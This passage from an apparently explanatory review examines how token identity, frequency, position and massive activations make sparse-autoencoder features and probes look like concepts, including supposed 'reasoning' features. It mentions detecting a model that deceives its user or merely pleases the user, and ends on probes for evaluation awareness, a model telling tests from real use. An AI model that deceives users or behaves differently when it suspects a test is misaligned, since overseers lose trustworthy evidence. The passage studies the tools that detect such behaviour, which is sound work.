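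The limit on the decoder is also looser than it appears. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Each soft-frozen direction could therefore move a long way towards real structure in the activations.

The fully trained SAEs were often better on other tests. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons between fully trained and restricted SAEs on each test. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better at finding a single feature that predicts a given concept in 21 comparisons, and at editing facts in the model's output in 20. The partly random SAEs therefore came surprisingly close to the fully trained ones, but usually did not match them.

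### A good approximation can miss most features

Researchers also judge SAEs by explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether a high value means the SAE has found the right features. They created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions and trained four types of SAE on them, each with 3,200 features. About 20 directions were active at a time, some far more often than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among those active most often.

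At the frequencies used, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% account for about 99%, so an SAE that leaves out the other 57% loses little accuracy.

Frequency was not the only difficulty. When all the directions were equally common, the other three types recovered almost none of them, despite explaining about two-thirds of the variance, while the fourth type recovered 99.9%. This advantage may be specific to artificial data. On real activations, the fourth type's partly random versions came about as close to its fully trained version as the other types' did to theirs.

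If real SAEs also favour common features, they may have no feature for a rare concept such as a model deceiving its user. Someone searching the labels for "deception" would still find features for stories and articles about deception, which are much more common.

Nobody can check the automatic labelling score on artificial data, because artificial directions have no texts to label. Chanin used artificial data to check other common scores for SAEs, and also tracked those scores while SAEs trained on a real model. Two of the six scores Chanin examined could get worse as training continued, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

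### Do the same features come back?

If a feature reflects something the network has learned, one might expect a new SAE trained on the same activations to find it again. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting values. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction whose cosine similarity to the feature's direction was at least 0.7. About half of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About a tenth were unstable, reappearing in 5% or fewer.

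Stable and unstable features had different kinds of labels. Among labels that scored above 0.7, "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Typical labels for unstable features described fragments such as "Tor" at the start of a word. GPT-5 could tell from the labels alone which group a feature belonged to, with 88% accuracy. Removing stable features also damaged the model's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to roughly equalize the activity lost.

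Gerasimov and colleagues then repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. Very few features were stable, although their labels could still get high detection scores. Even if the features of random networks mostly follow single tokens, which are the same in every run, the features may differ between runs because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs had only 16,384 features. Each SAE may have covered a different selection or grouping of tokens.

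Stability depends heavily on the size of the SAE, so no single matching rate can serve as a universal standard. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 92% of features had a match in a second run when the SAE had 512 features, but 55% did when it had 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93% for an SAE with 15 features. A researcher who cites a high matching rate as evidence for a label should therefore compare it with the rate for an SAE of the same size on a random network.

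An unstable feature isn't necessarily noise either. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different SAEs lay in much the same region of the activations, though their individual directions differed. They reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true directions lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the plane but divided it up differently each time. In such a case the network may well represent something real there, but a label on one of the directions describes how that SAE happened to divide the plane.

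Nor does stability make a label correct, since a feature that responds to fictional dialogue would probably reappear in nearly every run.

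## How do token identity, frequency and position pass for concepts?

A network's activations strongly reflect each token's identity, frequency and position, whatever the text is about. Most concepts correlate with at least one of these. For example, lies about money contain words for money, names of plants are rarer than names of months, and the conclusion of an argument usually comes near the end. A probe or feature can therefore score well on a concept by responding to a token's identity, frequency or position.

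### Can a probe simply memorize words?

A word can usually be identified from its activations, even in an untrained network. A flexible probe can use this to memorize a label for each word in its training data. If the label for most words rarely changes between contexts, as with parts of speech, the memorized labels also work well on the test data.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much a probe can memorize. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for 45 parts of speech. Then they made a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random, which the word kept wherever it occurred. "Dog" might always count as a preposition. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe has to learn them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

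$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose there are only two tags, noun and verb, every test word also occurs in the training data, and 90% of the test words have their usual tag. A probe that only memorizes each word's usual tag scores 90% on the real task, because it is wrong whenever a word such as "love" has its less common role. It scores 100% on the control task, where tags never depend on context, so its selectivity is −10 points. A probe that detects grammatical roles but cannot tell words apart might score 95% on the real task and 50% (chance) on the control task, for a selectivity of 45 points.

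Hewitt and Liang's actual probes were in between:

| Probe | ELMo layer | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

All four are about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the network with 1,000 hidden units would have done almost as well if the tags had been random. The control also affects which layer looks better, since layer 1 is slightly more accurate but layer 2 has higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1 is slightly more accurate because a probe can read word identity more easily there.

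Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorized words. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case in which selectivity gave the wrong ranking. A method that probes a model through a prompt got 74% on the control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone and not from the model.

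### The dead salmon test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on BERT with random weights. They averaged its activations over each of 300 sentences from film reviews, and a probe trained on these averages told positive sentences from negative ones better than chance.

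The main reason this time is probably word identity rather than multiple testing. Random layers still pass on which words a sentence contains, as they did for the SAE features of untrained networks, so a probe can learn that "awful" indicates negative sentiment.

Méloux and colleagues then used 1,000 sentences to compare the trained BERT with 20 copies with different random weights. Every layer of the trained model was far better than guessing, but none was significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random copies. In a third test, they probed Pythia-160M for the locations of places and compared it with copies that kept the trained embeddings but had random layers. The embeddings alone contained some information about location, and the trained model's last layers contained significantly more.

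The sentiment result undermines the usual comparison with guessing, which would have counted every layer as a success. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. With 20 random copies, a layer is significant at the usual 5% level only if it beats all of them, and the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers.

### When a feature is a word

Many SAE features respond to individual words too. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that 76% of features in layer 8 of GPT-2 are active on some token even when it appears alone, and that the remaining features look more semantic. The 76% are not necessarily word detectors, because a feature for deception could also be active on the word "liar" alone.

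In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a much stricter definition. They counted a feature as single-token if one word and its variants made up at least 60% of the 20 tokens that activated it most, and if its second-highest activation was at least 30% below its highest. Only 364 features in GPT-2's 12 layers met this definition, 91% of them in the first layer. The number rose to 4,227 when word fragments also counted, so estimates of how common such features are depend heavily on the definition.

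Only 64% of the automatic labels for the 364 features contained the word that most activates its feature. The other 36% described a word detector in other terms, so someone who read only the label might not realize that the feature detects a particular word.

For these features, the word is the correct label, not a confound. Cho and colleagues deleted single-token features from several models, this time choosing those whose directions closely matched a word's embedding. In 178 of 208 combinations of layer and SAE, deleting them significantly lowered the model's score for that word as the next token.

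### The nurses and the professors

The difference between a word and a concept matters when researchers use features to correct a classifier. In 2024, Marks and colleagues trained a probe to tell nurses from professors in short biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. Gender perfectly predicted profession in the training data. On test data where it did not, the probe was only 63% accurate. They looked through the SAE features that influenced the probe, deleted the 55 that seemed to be about gender, and trained the probe a little more. Accuracy rose to 93%, matching a probe trained on balanced data.

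This looks like evidence that SAEs can separate the concept of gender from the concept of a profession. But Karvonen and colleagues reported in 2025 that features of the embeddings alone can correct the probe. Embeddings contain no context, so a feature there can only detect tokens. A replication on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, without the extra training, gave these results on balanced data:

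| Correction | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all 55 features | 88.5% | 76% |
| Delete only the 10 embedding features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Delete only the other 45 features | 84% | 58.5% |
| Remove gendered words from the biographies | 93.7% | 89.2% |

The worst group is the combination of gender and profession on which the probe does worst. The last correction removes pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" before training the probe, and it needs no SAE. However, that probe used layer 1, while the others used layer 4, where removing the words gave only 86.5%.

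The SAE feature labels may still be correct, since words such as "she" and "his" provide most of the information about gender in a short English biography. But the task is too easy to show whether the method works for concepts that no short list of words identifies, such as the difference between doing what a user wants and doing what merely looks good to the user.

### Frequency

A probe for a category of mostly rare words could succeed by detecting rarity, because training can give rare words similar weights even if their meanings are unrelated. In its last step, a language model compares its activations with a list of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and the closer the match, the higher the probability it assigns to that token coming next. During training, the weights of the token that actually came next move towards the activations, and the weights of all the other tokens move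 away. Rare tokens hardly ever come next, so their weights mostly move away together.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, tested for this with 35 categories from WordNet, a database that sorts words into groups such as nouns for animals. At 32 points during Pythia-160M's training, they trained a probe for each category on two-thirds of the model's token weights and tested it on the rest. The probe wasn't trained on the test tokens, so it couldn't have memorized them. Median accuracy rose from 50% (chance) before the model's training to 87% at the end.

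They compared the probes with three controls:

| Control | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | The probe gets each token's frequency, length, spacing, type (such as capitalized or punctuation) and the overall size of its weights, but not the weights themselves | The median accuracy of the real probes was higher from step 512 onward |
| Matched random tokens | Random tokens with the same properties take the place of the category | 33 of 35 categories beat this control and the next by step 512, and all 35 did by step 1,000 |
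| Shuffled labels | The labels change places among tokens with the same properties | As above |

A category beats the control if it exceeds the 95th percentile of 20 random versions. About two of the 35 categories would do so by chance, so 33 doing so is strong evidence that the weights reflect more than frequency and the other matched properties. This result appeared by step 512, only 0.4% of the way through training. The comparison with metadata is less informative, because the median can be higher even if many individual categories aren't. Early in training, the metadata alone predicted some categories well.

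The matched controls did not account for variants of the same word. Tokens such as "dog" and "Dog" count as different tokens, and 37% of the category tokens in the test had a variant in the training data. When He and colleagues kept all variants of a word on the same side of the split between training and test data, the final median accuracy fell only from 87% to 84%, and 34 categories still beat the original controls from step 1,000 onward. But accuracy for nouns that describe relations fell to exactly 50%. This category, which has just 24 tokens from 14 words, had passed the two controls that match for frequency, length and token type, but its score had apparently come entirely from the probe recognizing variants of words in its training data.

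### Why the first token is so large

In most large language models, a few tokens have "massive activations", a few activations that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that other tokens direct most of their attention to these tokens. In Llama 2 7B, for example, attention from the third layer onward is mostly on two of them. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the tokens that attract attention in this way include the first token of a text, newlines, periods, commas and words such as "the" and "of". The first token is the most common case. It comes before all the others, so its activations cannot depend on the text that follows.

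Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced where the large values come from in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early steps of the network add them, the middle layers carry them along, and a few late steps add the same values with the opposite sign, which cancels them. The early step calculates something close to

$$\lambda\,(s^\top h)^2$$

where $h$ is the token's activations, $s$ is a fixed direction and $\lambda$ is a large number. Ordinary tokens barely align with $s$, so the result is small. For a token that does align with it, squaring and multiplying make the result enormous. Several activations share nearly the same $s$, which is why they become large together.

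A very large score on the first token can make text length look like a concept. Suppose a direction scores 500 on the first token and 1 on every other token, and a researcher averages the scores over each text. A 10-token text averages about 51, and a 100-token text about 6. If the lies in a dataset are shorter than the honest answers, these averages will separate the two almost perfectly.

### How massive activations distort SAEs

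Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. This makes explained variance a poor measure of how well an SAE reproduces everything else. Let $w$ be the share of the variance along that direction. The SAEs reproduce this part almost perfectly, so

$$\text{unexplained share of everything} \approx (1 - w) \times \text{unexplained share of the rest}$$

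When one part of the activations accounts for a share $w = 0.999$ of the total variance, an SAE can leave a third of the remaining variance unexplained and still explain more than 99.9% of the total. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that dominant part unexplained.

Massive activations also affect which features seem important. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they deleted each one. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features.

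An SAE can rebuild the dominant direction in many ways. It can use one feature that points along it, or several that point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. The main type of SAE studied limits only how many features are active at once, so its training does not favor the simpler solution, and each run finds a different one. Deleting one of several such features does a lot of damage because the others no longer cancel, so the damage does not show that the feature represents anything in particular.

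This seems to conflict with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that removing stable features does more harm, but the reversal is mostly limited to the top of the ranking. Across all features, the more important ones were slightly more likely to recur in every model that Delisle and Tan tested. Mistakes still matter most at the top, because that is where researchers usually look.

The paper's main remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Automatic labels for the most important features also improved on most of the models. On Pythia-1.4B, with one choice of labelling and scoring models, the AUROC for predicting a feature's activity from its label rose from 0.55 to 0.73. Scores also rose on GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two other Pythia models,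 but fell on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

Leaving out the first token is simpler but does not always work. It reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, where other tokens also have massive activations. Several published SAEs hardly have the problem. For the median SAE in the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections, for example, excluding the dominant direction raised the unexplained share of the variance by no more than about 5%.

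### Features that track position

Other features follow position more gradually. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examined features of Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Using 5,000 stretches of text, it measured how closely each feature's direction followed the distance from the start of the text, the last newline and the last period. Some features had a rank correlation above 0.4 in absolute value with at least one of these distances. Features that tracked position in the sentence or paragraph were common before layer 10, and features that tracked position in the whole text appeared throughout the model.

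They argue that these features are real signals, because a model has to track how far into a sentence it is to predict the next period. When they removed the directions of these frequently active features from the activations and trained a new SAE, almost no frequently active features appeared, so SAE training alone does not create them. The paragraph features also ignored newlines that the researchers inserted only for formatting, which suggests that they follow actual paragraph breaks. Labeling such a feature "conclusion" instead of "position in the paragraph" would be a mistake, even though "conclusion" might fit most of the texts where the feature is strongest.

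A control task can test for position as well as for words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on activations from a model's written reasoning to predict which would lead to success when copied into another run. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by using position alone. In one control, the researchers shuffled the success labels among activations from the same position. This kept each position's success rate but removed the link between success and the rest of the activation. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position cannot explain the whole result.

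### Token attributions have the same biases

Attribution methods, which estimate how much each token contributed to a classifier's output, can themselves favor certain tokens and positions. This can make them unreliable for checking whether a classifier relies on a surface cue. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of periods and commas. The labels were also random, so no token should matter more than another, and the highest attribution should be equally likely to fall on any position.

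The spread was often uneven, as measured by its distance from an even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. For ModernBERT on periods and commas, Vanilla Gradient, the simplest of the six methods, had a distance of 0.66 and was strongly biased toward the start of the sequence. Integrated Gradient, a more elaborate method, had a distance of only 0.16 but selected periods more often than commas.

Kamp and colleagues also trained both models to recognize sentences about causes, and both models did so almost perfectly. Each test text combined three sentences of the same kind in one of the six possible orders, so the most important sentence should have come first, second and last equally often. BERT's attributions slightly favored the last sentence. If an attribution method highlights a comma or the first token, the method itself may be responsible. A researcher can check by running the same method on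 a classifier trained on random labels.

### When does the property belong to the concept?

Removing all information about words and positions would often remove the concept too. A probe for parts of speech should use the fact that "the" is an article, and a feature for the ends of sentences should respond to periods. Such a property passes for a concept when the label implies more than the property itself. Researchers can test for this by varying the concept while keeping the property the same, as with "love" as a noun and as a verb. If the score doesn't change, the label should name the property instead.

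*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) builds a version of this rule into its labels. It has a language model read ten passages on which a feature is strongly active. The feature counts as a concept only if a single meaning or function is the best explanation for at least six of them and no surface rule, such as an exact word, a fixed phrase or punctuation, would be enough. Related words may still be present. This test would reject the label about people with authority that the "Stark" feature received. But the model is given only passages with strong activations, so it can't check whether the feature stays inactive when the same words appear without the concept. The test would also accept "deception" as a label for a feature that responds to fictional dialogue, since no simple surface rule covers such dialogue.

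Texts with deliberately misleading words provide a stronger test. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict three properties of the capability that a user's request calls for, and tested them on 220 requests whose wording pointed to the wrong answer. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three properties right for 60% of the requests. Three text-only classifiers, based on single words, short phrases and sentence embeddings, did so for 36–39%. The probes must have used information that these classifiers could not extract from the text, although a stronger text classifier might have extracted some of it.

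## Do features labelled "reasoning" respond to reasoning or to its usual words?

Many language models write out their work on a hard problem before answering it. This text, called a reasoning trace, has a recognizable vocabulary. For example, models often write "wait" when correcting a mistake and "let" when setting up a calculation. Several research groups have found SAE features that are much more active on reasoning traces than on other text, and have labelled them reasoning features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether features like these respond to the reasoning or to the vocabulary.

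### How a word can win the contrast

They began with contrastive selection, the usual way to find such features. They took 1,000 reasoning traces and 1,000 passages of general web text, and cut each to at most 64 tokens, or about 50 words. For each feature they recorded its highest strength in each text and calculated Cohen's d:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean on reasoning} - \text{mean on web text}}{s}$$

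where $s$ is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. The 100 features with the highest $d$ became the candidates. Ma and colleagues did this for six open models and two sets of traces, one about difficult mathematics problems and one about general questions. In the main experiments, the average $d$ of the candidates ranged from 0.68 to 1.04.

A feature that detects one word can score this high. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 on "wait" and 0 on everything else, and "wait" occurs in 40% of the reasoning texts and 2% of the web texts. The means are 0.40 and 0.02, the pooled standard deviation is about 0.36, and $d$ is about 1.05. Its AUROC is only 0.69, because most of the reasoning texts don't contain the word. When Ma and colleagues ranked one model's features by AUROC instead, the top 100 averaged 0.67, so these real candidates separated the two groups no better than the hypothetical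 "wait" feature.

The two groups of texts also differ in ways other than reasoning. The traces are mostly in the first person, and many are about mathematics. In the six Gemma 3 layers that Ma and colleagues compared, the two sets of traces shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 features. Two random lists would share fewer than one feature on average, so the sets have something in common, but most candidate features depended on which traces the researchers used.

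### Why an SAE might keep the word and lose the reasoning

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect features for the words of reasoning but none for reasoning itself. They write the activations on a reasoning trace as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ represents a cue that is the same in every trace, such as "wait". The vector $g$ represents everything that varies between traces, such as phrasing and how the model divides the problem into steps. Its components along $k-1$ other directions are independent and normally distributed, and its expected energy (the sum of its squared components) is 1.

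Now suppose an SAE already has one feature for each of these $k$ directions, and all the directions are perpendicular. Let the columns of $W$ be the directions. The SAE picks the strengths $z$ that minimize

$$\lVert h - Wz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

As in SAE training, the two terms penalize error and total strength. Because the directions are perpendicular, each strength can be solved for separately. It equals the component moved towards zero by $\lambda/2$, or zero if the component's magnitude is less than $\lambda/2$.

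The cue loses $\lambda/2$ only once. The rest has to pay the same price in every direction, and its components are small, with a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. If there are enough directions, nearly all of these components fall below $\lambda/2$ and disappear. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected energy that survives outside the cue is at most

$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

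With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, for example, the cue keeps 90% of its strength. At most 48% of the rest's energy survives if the rest covers 100 directions, and at most 0.3% if it covers 900. They prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest components instead of penalizing strength.

The theorem is presented as motivation, not as a description of real SAEs. It gives the SAE perfect directions from the start and ignores training. More seriously, it assumes that reasoning has no stable component of its own. If all passages in which a model changes its plan shared a direction, whatever their wording, the SAE would keep that direction for the same reason it keeps the one for "wait". The theorem explains why an SAE favours a stable property over a variable one, but the dispute is about whether reasoning is stable or variable in this sense.

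### Inserting the words

The first experiment tests whether the words that usually activate a feature are enough to activate it on their own. For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the single tokens, pairs and triples that activated it most in the traces. They inserted a few of these into 500 web passages, for example three tokens at the front or two pairs at random places. They tried eight insertion methods and classified each feature by the method with the largest effect, measured as Cohen's d between altered and unaltered passages.

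The table pools the 1,400 candidates from the main experiments. The third column converts $d$ into the chance that a random altered passage scores higher than a random unaltered one, assuming both groups of scores are normally distributed with the same spread.

| Class | Cohen's d | Chance that the altered passage scores higher | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 71% or more | 44% |
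| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 64–71% | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 56–64% | 18% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2 | Below 56% | 26% |

Ma and colleagues report that 45% to 90% of candidates respond to the words across 22 configurations (combinations of model, layer, traces and ranking method). That range counts all of the first three classes. It fits the 14 main configurations, but across all 22 the range is 43% to 96%.

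The weakest class shouldn't be given much weight, since an effect of 0.2 is barely better than chance. In the main configurations, 23% to 66% of candidates showed a large effect. This share also depends heavily on the model. In the two Gemma 2 models it was only 1% to 8%, so "most reasoning features are word detectors" would be a poor summary of those models.

The paper also reports activation strength for one layer of Gemma-3-12B. The candidates' average strength was 417 on web text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning text, and Ma and colleagues describe the last two as parity. But a few very strong features dominate these averages. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so for a typical candidate the inserted words accounted for only about a third of the difference between web text and reasoning text. Other words, or reasoning itself, might account for the rest. This layer had the most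 context-dependent features of any in the main experiments, so the words may explain more in other layers.

Another gap is that Ma and colleagues compared the altered passages only with unaltered ones, not with passages containing other inserted words. In the results they broke down by method, putting the words at the front worked best for 70% of features. Activations near the start of a text are often unusual, so any three stray words there might disturb some features. Inserting words that belong to a different feature would show how much of the effect depends on the feature's own words.

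Even a large and specific effect would show only that the words are enough to activate the feature, not that it responds to nothing else. A feature that tracks changes of plan might well respond to "wait", because the word is good evidence that a change of plan is coming. Distinguishing it from a word detector requires passages in which the model changes its plan without using the word. Ma and colleagues created such passages only for the context-dependent features, so they did not test whether the 74% of candidates that responded to inserted words would also respond to reasoning without those words.

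The experiment can also wrongly classify a feature as context-dependent when it responds to a fixed phrase. One candidate in Gemma-3-4B is active on the word "I", but only in the phrase "First, I need to". Inserting "I" into a web passage does not activate it, and the full phrase is longer than the triples that Ma and colleagues inserted, so the feature counted as context-dependent.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

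Of the 364 context-dependent features in the main experiments, Ma and colleagues examined 248, taking up to 20 from each configuration. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro the tokens and traces on which a feature was most active and asked it to guess what the feature detects. Gemini then tried to prove the "reasoning" label wrong in two ways:

- **False positives.** It wrote passages that fit its guess but contain no reasoning. A passage counted if the feature's strength exceeded half of its maximum on the traces.
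- **False negatives.** It paraphrased the traces that had activated the feature most, keeping the reasoning but changing the wording. A paraphrase counted if the feature's strength stayed below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini wrote five of each per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped early once it had three successes of each kind. Then it gave a verdict on the feature. None of the 248 features met the criteria for a reasoning feature, and Gemini's confidence was high for 236 of these verdicts. None of the 126 features that Ma and colleagues examined in additional models and with other rankings met the criteria either.

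A label such as "reasoning" or "planning a solution" would be wrong for the "First, I need to" feature. It was strongly active on a passage about a messy kitchen that begins "First, I need to wipe the table." One of the traces that activated it works out how many cookies each of three friends gets if they share nine. The feature was nearly inactive on a paraphrase that just divides 9 by 3 and gives the answer.

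Other counterexamples are less convincing. In one false positive, someone assembling a bookshelf needs to work out which board is the bottom piece and decides to look for the pre-drilled holes. In another, a prisoner plans to escape through a ventilation shaft. Gemini classified both as containing no reasoning, but many people would call them practical reasoning, and a feature for planning ought to respond to them.

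Some of the paraphrases have the opposite problem, because they keep the topic but lose the reasoning. One trace plans an answer about the ethics of AI by listing what the writer needs to consider, while its paraphrase just asserts that ethical risks are greatest when developers collect data. The paraphrase contains no planning, so a planning feature should be inactive on it. The procedure could not catch such cases, because it accepted a counterexample based on the feature's activation alone. The same model generated the passages, defined what counted as reasoning and produced the verdict.

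### Could any feature pass?

Under the strict definition behind these tests, a genuine reasoning feature must be reliably active on reasoning, stay inactive on the typical words when they appear without reasoning, and remain stable when the wording or style changes. Three failures of each kind, out of as many as 50 attempts, could be enough to reject a feature. A feature that correctly responds to two-thirds of paraphrases would reach three failures in only about nine attempts on average. Many useful detectors would fail a test like this, and without a positive control, such as a feature already known to follow a meaning across different wordings, a result of zero out of 248 is hard to interpret.

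Some features failed by more than a narrow margin, though. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features, and 47 of them needed only one. For each of those 47, at least three of the first five false positives must have activated the feature, and at least three of the first five paraphrases must have failed to activate it. If the counterexamples were sound, these features were poor detectors of reasoning even by a much looser standard.

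The feature that comes closest to passing is from *Beyond Token Scale*. An ordinary SAE processes one token at a time, but the paper's "Mean-Chunk" SAE first averages the activations over 32 to 512 tokens, so a single unusual word has less influence. The researchers looked for features for five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking (giving up on one approach and trying another). They fixed each feature and its threshold, then tested it on two sets of rewritten passages, one with the reasoning but not its usual words, and one with the words but not the reasoning.

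The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of the backtracking passages that lacked the usual words, while the features from two token-level SAEs detected under 5%. This supports Ma and colleagues' main finding about token-level features more convincingly than their own paraphrases do, because the Mean-Chunk result shows that the rewritten passages still contained something for a feature to detect. That need not be backtracking itself, since a passage about a change of plan will often mention an obstacle or a second attempt, and an average over many tokens could pick up this wider vocabulary.

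### The case for reasoning features

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) are among those who proposed reasoning features, in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*. They do not respond to the tests by Ma and colleagues, but several of their arguments are relevant to those tests. They studied a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. They deliberately started from words, comparing R1's traces with formal solutions to the same problems and choosing ten words that are typical of the traces and suggest uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

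They then scored each SAE feature by its share of the SAE's activity near these words, from two tokens before to three tokens after, compared with its share elsewhere. The score also favors features that are active around many of the ten words. A feature that is active around only one, such as a detector for "wait", gets no credit. This excludes single-word detectors more reliably than ranking by Cohen's d does, but it can't rule out a feature that responds to the whole vocabulary, because the score selects for such features. From the 200 highest-scoring features, the researchers chose 46 by hand as interpretable reasoning features.

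Ma and colleagues tested the same SAE but picked candidate features by Cohen's d, so their results do not directly cover these 46 features, though the two lists may overlap.

The most interesting evidence for the 46 features concerns their origin. Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE on the original Llama model and ordinary text, then continued its training on reasoning traces, on the reasoning model, or on both. They counted a feature as present if the new SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

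| What the SAE was trained on | Share of the 46 features present |
|---|---|
| Original model, ordinary text | 0% |
| Original model, then reasoning traces | 4% |
| Reasoning model, ordinary text | 0% |
| Reasoning model and traces, traces introduced first | 60% |
| Reasoning model and traces, reasoning model introduced first | 51% |

Only 4% of the features appeared when the original model read the traces. One might expect more if the features merely detected words, because the traces are full of those words. However, the reasoning model has also learned to write these words far more often, which could change the directions it uses for them. Large SAEs also often match each other poorly even on the same activations, so measuring the share of randomly chosen features present at each stage would show whether the 46 are unusual.

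Galichin and colleagues also steered the model by adding a feature's direction to its activations while it wrote. They tried ten features, nine of them chosen because they had improved results on another mathematics test. The best of the ten raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition, from 53.3% to 66.7%, a gain of four problems. The model's reasoning became slightly shorter, so the gain did not come from thinking for longer.

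Ma and colleagues found no such benefit from steering. They amplified three features in Gemma-3-12B, and scores on both of their benchmarks stayed the same or fell. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, amplifying one feature lowered accuracy from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the intervention probably disrupted the model's output in general, and the result is weak evidence about what the feature represents.

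Even if amplifying a feature improves a model's reasoning, the feature may not represent reasoning. Ma and colleagues argue that amplifying a feature for "wait" could make the model write "wait" more often, and the model might then check its work because it has learned to do so after that word. This matters less to someone who only wants to control the model. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) looks for features that make the keywords of a reasoning strategy more likely, then ranks them by how well they control the model. It reports that switching strategies this way raised accuracy by seven percentage points.

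For claims about representation, comparing a feature with other features is more informative than a benchmark score. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo found features specific to a model trained on mathematics that reappeared across training runs. However, the effect of removing them was not detectably more specific to the task than the effect of removing random features of matched size.

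Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast. They do not rule out that some features respond to both words and reasoning, or that the model represents reasoning across many features at once. In their own theory, they assume something like the second possibility: the varied part of reasoning is fully present in the model's activations, and only the SAE discards it.

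## Do probes for evaluation awareness detect a test or the layout of a test?

Many benchmark questions offer four answer options labeled A to D, a layout people rarely use when they write to a chatbot. A probe for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, could therefore succeed by detecting the layout.

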